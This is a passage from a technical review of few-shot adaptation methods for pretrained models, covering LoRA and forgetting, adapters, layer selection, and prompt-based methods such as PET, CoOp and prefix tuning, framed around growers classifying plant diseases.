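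Gradual unfreezing alone tied with full fine-tuning on two datasets. Combined with graded learning rates, it helped on two and hurt on the third. The complete recipe did best on the two datasets where that combination helped, but Howard and Ruder didn't test full fine-tuning with both of the other changes, so unfreezing may have contributed little to the result.

With only 100 labelled examples, the complete recipe matched training from scratch on 10 times as many film reviews and 20 times as many news stories. This is good evidence for pre-training when labels are scarce, but it doesn't isolate the effect of unfreezing either.

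Gradual unfreezing did less well in later tests. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) found that it made results slightly worse on every task, though it sped up training and a better schedule might have helped. In image tests by Lee, Chen and colleagues, unfreezing from the last layer down scored below full fine-tuning on all seven tasks.

### Choosing which layers to train

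Lee, Chen and colleagues trained one block of layers and froze the rest. Training the best block beat full fine-tuning on all seven tasks, and which block was best depended on what had changed between the original and new data. The first block worked best for blurred or noisy photographs, a middle block for new subtypes of familiar classes, and the last layer for changed labels.

Two further tests used CLIP's ViT-Base, the network the growers might choose. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

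| Layers trained | Medical images from other hospitals | Satellite images of other regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| Patch embedding (the first layer) | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 |

Hospitals differ mainly in lighting, which the first layer can correct. Regions differ in the shape and spacing of buildings, which later layers represent.

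A version of the earlier three-weight model, v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), shows how training every weight can do worse than training only some of them. Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂, but x₂ was always zero in pre-training, which ended with v = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. The only new example is (0, 1), with a correct answer of 1. Training only the backbone raises b₂ to 1, which makes the model right for every input. Full fine-tuning also changes v. The difference v² − b₂² keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends at v ≈ 1.27 and b₂ ≈ 0.79. The model gets the new example right, but for the old input (1, 0) it now predicts 1.27 instead of 1.

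On corrupted photographs, training only the first block helped even with one labelled image per class, and its advantage over full fine-tuning shrank as labels increased. However, that network was already trained on the ten classes and only had to adapt to the corruption, while the growers need a head for diseases their network has never classified. Finding the best block also took a separate run for each block and extra labelled images to compare them. An automatic rule that set each layer's learning rate by the size of its gradient relative to its weights needed only one run, and it matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven tasks.

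### Biases, adapters and LoRA

One layer of ViT-Base still has about 7 million weights. Other methods train only a few numbers in every layer. Most layers compute Wx + b, and bias-only tuning freezes W and trains b, which shifts each output by an amount that doesn't depend on the input. This can activate a feature that was always below the next step's threshold, but W still determines which combinations of inputs the layer responds to.

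An adapter is a small network added between existing layers. It turns features h into h + Uσ(Dh), where D reduces 768 numbers to, say, 8, σ is a nonlinear function, and U expands the result back to 768. U usually starts at or near zero, so at first the model behaves as before. Each adapter can build new features, but only from a few combinations of the old ones, and it remains in the network, adding computation.

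LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a trainable term to a frozen weight matrix:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n. The rank r is small, and α is a constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 8, B and A together have 4,096 × 8 + 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights, or 0.39% of the 16,777,216 in W. After training, the product can be added to W, so the model takes no more computation to run than the original.

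For an input x, the new term is proportional to B(Ax). The matrix A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to 8, and B turns those 8 into a change in the output. The change is therefore always a combination of B's eight columns, and it is zero when Ax = 0.

B starts at zero and A at random values. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix, the gradient for B is (α/r)GAᵀ and the gradient for A is (α/r)BᵀG, which is zero at first because B is zero. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, use this to compare the first step of plain gradient descent under each method:

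full fine-tuning: −ηG

LoRA: −η(α/r)²GAᵀA

LoRA's first step uses only the part of the full fine-tuning step that lies in the span of the random rows of its matrix A, so the two methods update the weights differently from the start, even on the same examples.

| Method | What training can change | What stays fixed | Numbers trained in ViT-Base, with a ten-disease head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | How much each feature counts | The features | 7,690 |
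| Biases only | The level of each feature | All weight matrices in the backbone | about 111,000 |
| Adapters of width 8, two per layer | Features passing between layers | The original layers | about 321,000 |
| LoRA of rank 8 on every matrix in the 12 layers | Each matrix's output, in eight directions | The rest of each matrix's output, for a given input | about 1.3 million |
| One layer | Everything in that layer | The other layers | about 7.1 million |
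| Gradual unfreezing | Everything, by the end | Nothing | about 86 million |

### Few weights can make a large change

Changing a single number can ruin a classifier. If the growers added 100 to the offset for rust, the classifier would label practically every photograph "rust". Similarly, a rank-one LoRA update can remove the strongest pattern in a weight matrix. If that pattern is σuvᵀ, setting B = −σu and A = vᵀ, with α/r = 1, subtracts its contribution from every output of the matrix, which changes the input to all later layers. LoRA can therefore remove a misleading feature, which a probe can't do, but it can remove a useful one just as easily.

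The size of the update matters more than the number of trained weights. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) studied a simplified transformer in which forgetting set in sharply as the update grew and also depended on the network's depth. In Luo, Zhang and colleagues' few-shot tests, LoRA changed the weights much more than full fine-tuning did.

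The original weights are still available, and removing BA restores the old model exactly as long as nobody has merged it into W. The growers could switch LoRA on for leaves and off for everything else, so forgetting matters mainly when one adapted model has to handle both.

The quality of the frozen backbone also limits what LoRA can learn. *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a rank-one update trained on limited data. Errors left over from pre-training act like noise during fine-tuning, so a poorer backbone makes the same examples less informative.

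### How much LoRA forgets

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on code and mathematics. One set of experiments used questions with answers (73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics), and the other used up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. They tuned the learning rate for each method and tested LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They measured old abilities by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

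| Training data | New skill, full fine-tuning | New skill, LoRA rank 256 | Old abilities, full fine-tuning | Old abilities, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code questions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Mathematics questions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| Code text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |

The new-skill scores are each method's best, while the other scores come from long training runs, so the scores in a row don't always come from the same model. LoRA forgot much less when trained on code, but only slightly less when trained on mathematics. Lower ranks learned less and forgot less. On code questions, rank 16 reached only 35.8% after four passes through the data.

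A method that learns less tends to forget less, so it is fairer to compare models that learned equally well. On code questions, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning and still forgot less. Weight decay and dropout did not have this benefit. On mathematics questions, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

Biderman and colleagues also measured the rank of the weight changes that full fine-tuning made when training on code. Even at 250 million tokens, the earliest point they examined, capturing 90% of the variation in those changes required a rank 10 to 100 times that of typical LoRA settings. Full fine-tuning therefore did not produce a low-rank solution, though one may still exist.

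Shuttleworth and colleagues investigated the source of LoRA's forgetting by comparing the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after training. LoRA often added singular vectors that had large singular values and were unlike any of the original vectors. They call these intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them among the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in each matrix.

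To test whether intruders cause forgetting, they weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a RoBERTa-base language model fine-tuned to detect duplicate questions, reducing these intruders to 70% of their strength removed 33% of the forgetting without lowering accuracy. Weakening a neighbouring original pattern instead made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders cause part of LoRA's forgetting. In their main comparison, full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA despite having almost no intruders, so its forgetting must have another cause.

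LoRA lost its advantage at high learning rates, where it had more intruder dimensions and forgot more than full fine-tuning. It also forgot more when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA update into the weights before the next task, especially at low ranks.

Newer results vary just as widely. In *Least but not Last* (2026), LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning on one dataset (6.62 against 5.30) and less on another (0.43 against 2.69). On the first dataset, forgetting ranged from about 2 to 48 across LoRA variants. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found a substantial loss under plain LoRA. Adding a penalty on the update reduced that loss by roughly 4 percentage points, so freezing and regularisation can work together.

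### When LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, measured only learning, not forgetting. It compared ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, tuning the learning rate separately for each case. On instruction and reasoning data, high-rank LoRA learned about as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower ranks kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at smaller ranks, which Thinking Machines attributes to the update running out of capacity. LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning with very large batches, whatever its rank.

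Where LoRA was applied in the network mattered more than the number of trainable weights. It worked worse on the attention matrices alone, with 250 million trainable weights, than on the feed-forward matrices alone, with 240 million. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank one matched full fine-tuning. Each attempt at a problem gives only about one bit of information, whether the answer was right, so about 320,000 attempts supply far fewer bits than a rank-one update has weights (3 million).

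The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The experiments that found this measured loss and reward on the new task but not forgetting. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' tests, LoRA forgot more at higher learning rates, so choosing a rate only for the new task may make the model lose some old abilities.

### Are small language models full?

Nair and Tao argue that freezing is essential for small language models. They say models with fewer than about 500 million weights store knowledge so densely that full fine-tuning has to overwrite some of it. They trained five models on 10,000 mathematics problems from the OrcaMath collection. The table gives accuracy in percent before training, after full fine-tuning and after rank-8 LoRA.

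| Model | OrcaMath | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million weights | 6.0 / 4.8 / 6.0 | 1.4 / 1.4 / 1.7 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 11.5 / 9.2 / 14.8 | 4.2 / 3.8 / 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 500 million | 25.0 / 35.6 / 36.0 | 35.6 / 38.6 / 39.3 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 7.0 / 10.4 / 6.8 | 1.2 / 4.0 / 3.5 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 18.5 / 24.2 / 22.1 | 15.2 / 19.8 / 18.5 |

The pattern fits Nair and Tao's account, but they never measured capacity, and one of their results suggests another cause. In the smallest model, the training loss levelled off at about 0.82 under full fine-tuning and 0.74 under LoRA. Full fine-tuning can reach every set of weights that LoRA can, by moving W to W + (α/r)BA, so a shortage of capacity can't explain why full fine-tuning fitted the training data worse. Poor optimisation can explain it. Nair and Tao used a single learning rate for full fine-tuning across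 all five models, although Thinking Machines found that the best rate varies with a model's width.

Nair and Tao also cite large gradients as a sign of instability. But OLMo had larger gradients than Qwen under full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning gave OLMo its best score on three of four tests. The most dramatic failure was a fall to zero on SVAMP, a set of word problems, but the starting score was only 2.33%, and LoRA also fell, to 1.00%. Nair and Tao report no repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

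Their theory also has problems. They attribute intruder dimensions to full fine-tuning, but Shuttleworth and colleagues measured the opposite. They also say LoRA keeps a model close to its original weights because the change can't exceed (α/r)‖B‖‖A‖, but this limit isn't fixed, because B and A can grow during training.

A general size threshold is also hard to reconcile with Shuttleworth and colleagues' tests on RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million weights, because full fine-tuning and LoRA reached similar accuracy on six classification tasks. Small models can run out of capacity, as Marek and colleagues found with their 6-million-weight model, but showing that this happened in Nair and Tao's experiments would require tuned learning rates and copies of one model pre-trained on different amounts of data. Nair and Tao's results support LoRA as a safer choice under their settings, but don't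 support their explanation of why it is safer.

### What might carry over to 50 photographs

The smallest dataset that Thinking Machines reports has 10,000 examples, the same number that Nair and Tao used, and Biderman and colleagues trained on far more. The growers have only fifty labels, so they are unlikely to run into LoRA's capacity limit. With ten possible answers, those labels carry at most 50 × log₂10, or about 166 bits. Even a linear probe has 7,690 weights, so the growers' problem is that too many different settings of the weights fit the labels.

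One result suggests that LoRA might forget less with few labels. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained on smaller portions of MNLI, rank-8 LoRA produced fewer intruder dimensions, though the number for rank-1 LoRA stayed about the same. They did not measure forgetting in that experiment, and even a small portion of MNLI may be much larger than the growers' collection.

The learning rate is harder to choose. Thinking Machines found preliminary evidence that LoRA works best at roughly 15 times the learning rate for full fine-tuning in runs of under about 100 steps. The growers' training would be about that short, but the evidence comes from language models and doesn't cover forgetting. If the growers need the network's old abilities, they can preserve them by keeping the LoRA weights separate and switching them off for other work.

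## Prompting language and vision-language models

A new head causes part of the damage in fine-tuning, because it starts without useful weights and its early errors change the backbone. Prompting can avoid the new head by restating the task in the form the model was trained on. A language model that learned to fill in missing words gets a sentence with a missing word, and CLIP, which learned to match images with text, gets a sentence for each possible answer. This removes a mismatch in output format, but not in inputs or level of detail.

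### A review with a missing word

Suppose someone wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and one review reads "The plot made no sense." A new head would start by giving each answer a probability of about 50%. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, instead turn each text into a cloze question, a passage with a gap to fill. They worked with restaurant reviews, but one of their patterns also suits films:

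The plot made no sense. All in all, it was ___.

They also choose a word for each label, such as "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. The pre-trained model already has an output layer that scores every word in its vocabulary for the gap, so the classifier only has to compare two of those scores. If P(x) is the review with the gap added, v(l) the word for label l, and M the model's score for a word in the gap, the probability of label l is

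q(l | x) = exp(M(v(l) | P(x))) / Σₖ exp(M(v(k) | P(x)))

If the model gives "terrible" a score of 4 and "great" a score of 1, it predicts with a probability of about 95% that the review is negative, without using any labelled reviews.

The wording of a prompt also supplies information that a few labels can't. Suppose a review that praises a pizza has label 0, and one that complains about the price of sushi has label 1. It is then unclear how to label a third review that calls the pizza average and not worth the price, because the task could be about the quality of the food or about mentions of price. A sentence describing the task resolves the ambiguity.

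Schick and Schütze combined this format with training in a method called pattern-exploiting training (PET). They fine-tuned a separate copy of RoBERTa-large, a language model similar to BERT, for each of several patterns. They then used the copies together to label a large set of unlabelled texts, and trained an ordinary classifier on those labels. This classifier has a new head, but it trains on far more than a handful of examples. The table gives accuracy in percent and the total number of labels across all classes.

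| Labels | Method | Restaurant ratings (5 classes) | News topics (4) | Question topics (10) | Sentence pairs (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cloze question, average over patterns | 33.8 | 69.5 | 44.0 | 39.1 |
| 10 | Standard fine-tuning | 21.1 | 25.0 | 10.1 | 34.2 |
| 10 | PET | 52.9 | 87.5 | 63.8 | 41.8 |
| 50 | Standard fine-tuning | 44.8 | 82.1 | 52.5 | 45.6 |
| 50 | PET | 60.0 | 86.3 | 66.2 | 63.9 |
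| 1,000 | Standard fine-tuning | 63.0 | 86.9 | 70.5 | 73.1 |
| 1,000 | PET | 64.8 | 86.9 | 72.7 | 85.3 |

With ten labels, standard fine-tuning did no better than guessing on any of the four tasks, and worse than prompting the model with a cloze question without fine-tuning it. The question-topic task with 50 labels is closest to the growers' problem because it has ten classes and about five labels per class. On that task, PET beat standard fine-tuning by almost 14 points.

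PET also benefits from unlabelled text and from combining several patterns, so the format may not explain the whole gain. But with ten labels, even the weakest single pattern reached 39.6% on restaurant ratings, 82.1% on news and 50.2% on question topics. On the sentence pairs, the weakest pattern reached only 36.4%, barely above chance. When Schick and Schütze pre-trained the standard classifier further on the unlabelled restaurant reviews, it improved but still did clearly worse than PET. The format seems to explain most of the advantage on the three topic and rating tasks.

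PET updates all the weights, so it can cause forgetting. Schick and Schütze considered this a risk with so few examples and added the original pre-training task to the loss:

L = (1 − α)·L_classification + α·L_missing words

with α = 0.0001, a small value because the second loss is usually much larger. This resembles replay, except that the text comes from the new task. It helped a lot with ten labels and less with more, sometimes even lowering accuracy. They measured only accuracy on the new task, so the gain isn't direct evidence that the model forgot less.

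### Examples in the prompt

A prompt can also contain a few labelled reviews, followed by the one to classify. OpenAI's GPT-3 made this method well known in 2020. The examples change only the input, and no training takes place.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain prompting as Bayesian prediction, in which evidence changes the probability of each possibility. Suppose a one-word verdict follows a review 10% of the time in the pre-training text. If a labelled example is 50 times as likely under this pattern as under the alternatives, one example raises the pattern's probability from 10% to 85%, and two raise it to 99.6%. But a pattern that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero however many examples the prompt contains. Genewein and colleagues likewise conclude that overcoming some limits of prompting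 requires changing the model's weights.

The number of examples that fit into the input also limits this method. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, GPT-3 with examples in the prompt scored 71.8, while a fully fine-tuned T5, a Google model with a sixteenth as many weights, scored 89.3. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, cite this gap as a reason to learn prompts by gradient descent. Models have improved greatly since then, and the gap is now only of historical interest.

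### Learned prompt vectors

A language model first turns each token of its input into a vector. An input of n tokens becomes a table X with n rows, and Lester and colleagues place p extra rows, P, in front of it. Training then looks for the P that maximises

log Pr(Y | [P; X]; θ, P)

where Y is the correct answer as text and θ stands for the model's weights. Backpropagation computes gradients through the whole network, but each gradient step changes only P. Unlike a written prompt, P doesn't have to correspond to any words. Five vectors for the largest T5, which has 11 billion weights, contain 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers.

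Learned prompts worked much better in large models. *SPoT* (Vu, Lester and colleagues, 2021) reports an average SuperGLUE score of 63.1 for learned prompts and 73.7 for full fine-tuning on a T5 with 220 million weights. With 11 billion weights, the scores were 88.8 and 89.9. The prompts were trained on the full datasets, which had from 250 to about 100,000 examples, so the results don't show how well the method works with 50 labels.

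Lester and colleagues also found a clear case of harm from objective mismatch. T5's pre-training replaced stretches of text with special markers, and the model had to write out each missing stretch after its marker. It therefore never had to produce ordinary text without markers. Fine-tuning can easily change this behavior, but a prompt often couldn't. On many tasks, the three middle sizes of T5 never learned to give a valid answer and scored 0%, because they copied pieces of the input or wrote nothing.

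Lester and colleagues trained T5 to continue ordinary text for another 100,000 steps, a tenth as many as in the original pre-training. Prompting then worked at all five model sizes, whereas before the extra training it had worked well only on the largest. Because they changed the objective and kept the architecture, this is good evidence that the original objective caused the problem. At least in smaller models, a mismatched pre-training objective can therefore cause a method that leaves the weights unchanged to fail, even though fine-tuning easily corrects the mismatch.

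Keeping the model frozen may also help when test inputs differ from the training data. Lester and colleagues adapted the largest T5 to answer questions about Wikipedia articles, then tested it on other texts. On textbook questions, the learned prompt scored 66.8 and full fine-tuning scored 54.3. On five other collections, the two methods scored within two points of each other, and the prompt was ahead on three.

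### How a learned prompt lowers CLIP's accuracy on new classes

CLIP's accuracy depends heavily on the wording of its prompts. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, therefore replaced the words around a class name with learned vectors, a method they call CoOp. The prompt for class c becomes

t_c = (v₁, v₂, …, v_M, name of c)

and all classes share the vectors v₁ to v_M. If g(t_c) is the text network's output and x the image's vector, the probability of class y is

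p(y | x) = exp(cos(x, g(t_y))/τ) / Σ_c exp(cos(x, g(t_c))/τ)

where cos is cosine similarity and τ is a constant from CLIP's pre-training. Gradient descent changes only the shared vectors. With four vectors of 512 numbers each, that is 2,048 numbers.

After CoOp training, CLIP can still accept a new class by name, so researchers can test whether the training makes it worse at recognising new classes. In *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) split the classes of each of 11 image datasets into two halves, base and novel. They trained on 16 labelled images per base class, somewhat more than few-shot studies usually allow, and tested the base and novel classes separately. CLIP's image network was a ViT-Base. The last column gives the harmonic mean of base accuracy B and novel accuracy N, 2BN/(B + N), which is low when either is low.

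| Method | Base classes | Novel classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with handwritten prompts | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 |
| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 | 71.69 | 75.83 |

Compared with CLIP, CoOp raised accuracy on base classes by 13 points but lowered it on novel classes by 11, and it did worse on the novel classes of all 11 datasets. On a dataset of textures, accuracy on novel classes fell from 59.90% to 41.18%. CLIP's weights were frozen throughout, so freezing the backbone does not guarantee that the whole system keeps its abilities.

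The shared vectors explain how this can happen. Suppose CLIP has only two features, colour and shape, and the learned prompt multiplies them by a and b in every class's text vector. The text vector for rust is (1, 0.5) and the one for scab is (−1, −0.5). A training photograph of rust has features (0.4, −1). With the dot product as a simple measure of similarity, the score for rust minus the score for scab is

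0.8a − b

At first, a and b are both 1, so the difference is −0.2 and the classifier wrongly predicts scab. Gradient descent raises a and lowers b. At a = 1.4 and b = 0.5, the difference is 0.62 and the prediction is correct.

Suppose the growers add mildew and blight, with text vectors (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1). A photograph of mildew has features (−1, 0.8), so mildew's score exceeds blight's by 1.6b − a. This difference is 0.6 with the original prompt but −0.6 with the learned prompt, so the classifier wrongly predicts blight. Nothing in training preserved shape, because the base classes could be distinguished without it.

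The drop caused by training may be somewhat smaller than 11 points. CLIP's developers tuned its handwritten prompts on all the test classes, including the novel ones, while CoOp started from the generic phrase "a photo of a". Using that phrase for CLIP as well would give a cleaner baseline.

A learned prompt can help with new kinds of image of known classes and still do harm when the classes change, so the two cases need separate tests. When Zhou and colleagues trained CoOp on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it did better than CLIP on four shifted versions of ImageNet. On the sketch version, for example, CoOp's accuracy was 47.99% and CLIP's was 46.15%.

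CoCoOp, the method that Zhou and colleagues proposed as a remedy, adjusts the prompt to each image. A small network h takes the image's features and produces one vector, which CoCoOp adds to every prompt vector:

vₘ(x) = vₘ + h(x)

Training updates both the shared vectors and h. CoCoOp recovered most of the lost accuracy on novel classes but lowered accuracy on the base classes by about two points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a prompt fitted to each image depends less on a particular set of classes. They also checked whether the extra parameters were responsible. On ImageNet, CoOp with 60 vectors had nearly as many parameters as CoCoOp but reached only 65.34% on novel classes, against 70.43% for CoCoOp. Adding parameters alone didn't help, but this doesn't prove their explanation.

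CoCoOp still did worse than CLIP on the novel classes in 7 of the 11 datasets. It is also slow because it has to run all the class prompts through the text network again for every image.

### Keeping the learned prompt close to the handwritten one

Later methods restrict the learned prompt directly, much as L2-SP restricts weights. KgCoOp, from *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* (2023), penalises changes to the text vectors of the training classes. Such a penalty has the form

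L = L_classification + λ · (1/C) Σ_c ‖w_c − w_c⁰‖²

where C is the number of training classes, w_c is class c's text vector under the learned prompt, and w_c⁰ is its vector under a handwritten one. The classes share one learned context, so keeping the base classes' vectors near their old positions should also limit changes to the others.

In the two-feature example, a penalty might stop training at a = 1.16 and b = 0.8. Rust then scores 0.13 higher than scab, and mildew scores 0.12 higher than blight, so both predictions are right.

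ProGrad restricts the direction of each gradient step instead. As *MSGCoOp* (2025) describes it, ProGrad updates the prompt only in directions that agree with zero-shot CLIP's predictions. Suppose d is the step that best fits the new labels and k is the step that would bring the predictions closer to CLIP's original ones. If the two conflict, meaning that d · k is negative, a projection removes the conflicting part:

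d′ = d − (d · k / ‖k‖²) k

For d = (3, −1) and k = (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The prompt still moves in the direction that helps with the new labels but no longer moves against CLIP's predictions.

PromptSRC also regularises towards the handwritten prompt. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares it with CoOp and KgCoOp on PE-Core, a newer and better image-text model. Zero-shot accuracy on novel classes was 85.8%. CoOp still lowered it to 81.3%, while the two regularised methods raised it slightly, KgCoOp to 86.8% and PromptSRC to 86.3%.

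*Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a penalty on a single prompt can't fully solve the problem because that prompt has to serve two objectives, and changing λ or the form of the penalty only selects a different compromise between them. The compromise above got both predictions right, but by much smaller margins than the 0.62 and 0.60 that two separate prompts would give. The paper therefore trains a prompt for each objective and averages the two with a ratio the user can choose after training, similar to how WiSE-FT averages model weights.

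*ProCAP* (2026), which adds prompts to nine layers of a frozen CLIP with a ViT-Base, reports one of the strongest recent results on the original test. With 16 labels per base class, it reached 85.43% on base classes and 77.61% on novel ones, a harmonic mean of 81.33%. It beat CoOp on the base classes. It also beat zero-shot CLIP by more than three points on the novel classes, which shows that learning a prompt from some classes can improve accuracy on others.

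The trade-off also occurs when CLIP is adapted with LoRA instead of prompts. *MMLoP* (2026) lists results for this method, CLIP-LoRA, of 85.32% on base classes and 70.63% on novel ones. CLIP-LoRA lost less on novel classes than CoOp did, but more than CoCoOp.

However, a method can have a high harmonic mean without having found better prompts. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* also tested a simple alternative that trains a probe on frozen features for the base classes and leaves the novel classes to zero-shot CLIP. With features from CLIP and another image network, DINOv3, this gave 88.8% on base classes and 74.3% on novel classes, a harmonic mean of 80.9. It loses nothing on novel classes because it never adapts the classifier for them.

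That works well when the two groups of classes are separate, as they are in this test, but the growers won't know in advance whether a photograph shows one of their ten diseases or a new one. When Zhou and colleagues put base and novel classes in one list, average accuracy was 65.22% for CLIP, 65.55% for CoOp and 69.13% for CoCoOp, so CoOp's training had almost no net benefit.

### Losses that end when the prompt is removed

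CoOp leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, so the knowledge it seems to lose is still in the model. Switching back to the handwritten prompt restores the original 74.22% accuracy on novel classes. The learned prompt only suppresses this knowledge, but while it is in place, the loss matters as much to a user as any other.

A sorting experiment in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023) shows both kinds of loss. Petrov, Torr and Bibi trained a small transformer to sort digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Full fine-tuning on descending order raised accuracy on the new task to 85% but reduced accuracy on the old one to 0%. To recover the old ability, they would need a saved copy of the weights or more training.

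Petrov and colleagues then used a prefix, a set of learned vectors placed before the input to every layer. They pre-trained another small transformer on four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two. Nothing in the input showed which task to do, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98% and lowered accuracy on the others to 1% or less. Because the weights were frozen, removing the prefix must restore the original behaviour on all four.

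As with LoRA weights kept separate from the model, the loss matters mainly when one prompt has to handle both old and new classes. A company that runs one frozen language model for many tasks can attach a different prompt to each request, even within the same batch.

PET offers no such option, because it changes the weights. Any forgetting it causes lasts until someone retrains the model or restores a copy.

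### What a prompt can make a model do

A transformer's attention layer gives each position in the input a set of attention weights, which add up to 1, and uses them to combine information from all positions. A prefix vector s takes some share α of the attention, leaving 1 − α for the actual input. Petrov and colleagues show that the layer's output at a position changes from t to

t′ = α·W_V·s + (1 − α)·t

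where W_V is one of the layer's frozen matrices. The prefix therefore shrinks the old output and adds a vector whose direction doesn't depend on the input. Suppose a position gives three words attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prefix takes half the attention. The words now get 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first still receives twice as much as the second. A longer prefix gives more directions for the added vector but doesn't change these proportions.

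Full fine-tuning can change the proportions, which explains the result on descending order. The model that sorted in ascending order had learned to attend to the smallest digits first. Sorting in descending order requires attending to the largest first, and a prefix reached 0% on that task. The model pre-trained on four tasks already had attention patterns for both directions, so a prefix only had to select one.

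A prefix can also combine abilities a model learned in pre-training. Petrov and colleagues pre-trained a 40-layer transformer on the same four tasks, then trained prefixes for two new ones. Accuracy reached 93% on sorting the digits and adding one to each, which combines two of the pre-training tasks, but was 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs.

The formula applies strictly to a single layer. In a deeper network, the vector that a prefix adds in one layer becomes part of the next layer's input, so it can change attention there. Petrov and colleagues find this effect more limited than that of fine-tuning. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention in language models considerably but still performed badly, and concludes that fixed attention isn't the main reason for their poor performance. It suggests that a prefix has less effect when the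 input is long compared with the prefix.

A particular pre-trained transformer may not be able to do everything that some transformer can. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which a single learned vector can specify any mapping from one input token to one output token. The vector works as a lookup table, and the weights are designed to read it. Pre-training doesn't normally produce such weights. Their later paper, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024), reaches the more optimistic conclusion stated in its title, so the 2023 result shouldn't be read as a limit on every transformer.

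The limits of prompting may not matter much to growers who want to identify plant diseases. In Luo, Zhang and colleagues' few-shot tests on these diseases, learned prompt vectors for CLIP's image encoder did slightly better than full fine-tuning, presumably because CLIP already had most of the features the task required. Prompting is less promising when the features are missing, as they might be for medical scans.

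Adding vectors to every layer makes a prompt more powerful. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), performance dropped significantly when training changed only vectors at the input. With little data, initializing the vectors with the model's activations for real words also worked better than initializing them randomly.

### Starting from another task's prompt

Vu and colleagues' method, SPoT, transfers prompts between tasks. It first learns a prompt on a source task with plenty of data, then uses it as the starting point for the target task's prompt, keeping the language model frozen throughout. Using a mixture of eight source tasks raised the average SuperGLUE score of a T5 model with 220 million weights from 63.1 to 73.2, close to the 73.7 from full fine-tuning.

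The choice of source task matters a great deal. Vu and colleagues tested 16 source tasks on each of ten target tasks. The table shows average scores over three runs for three of the targets, which have 250 to 554 training examples.

| Starting prompt | CB (does one text imply another?) | WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | COPA (sentence completion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source task | 92.7 | 71.5 | 56.7 |
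| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 97.0 | 71.8 | 69.3 |
| ReCoRD (questions about a text) | 74.1 | 77.2 | 59.3 |
| MultiRC (questions about a text) | 80.0 | 69.2 | 56.0 |

The ReCoRD prompt lowered the CB score by 18.6 points and raised the WSC score by 5.7. The drop on CB is negative transfer in the strict sense, though it comes from the source prompt and not from T5's pre-training. Vu and colleagues trained each prompt for 100,000 steps on the target task and kept the version that did best on validation data. Even so, 14 of the 16 source tasks lowered the CB score, so more training evidently doesn't always make up for a poor initial prompt.

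Vu and colleagues tried to predict which source tasks would help a target task by briefly training a prompt on each task and measuring the cosine similarity between the source and target prompts. Sources with more similar prompts tended to transfer better, but the correlation was clearly significant on only four of the ten targets. Choosing the most similar source raised the average score from 74.7 to 76.7. Trying all 48 source prompts (three for each task) and keeping the best raised it to 80.7, and trying only the 15 most similar raised it to about 80.

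The growers could start from a prompt learned on the diseases of a related crop, but they would have to hold back some of their 50 photographs to find out whether it helped. An intuitive judgement of similarity isn't a reliable guide, since ReCoRD helped WSC, a quite different task.

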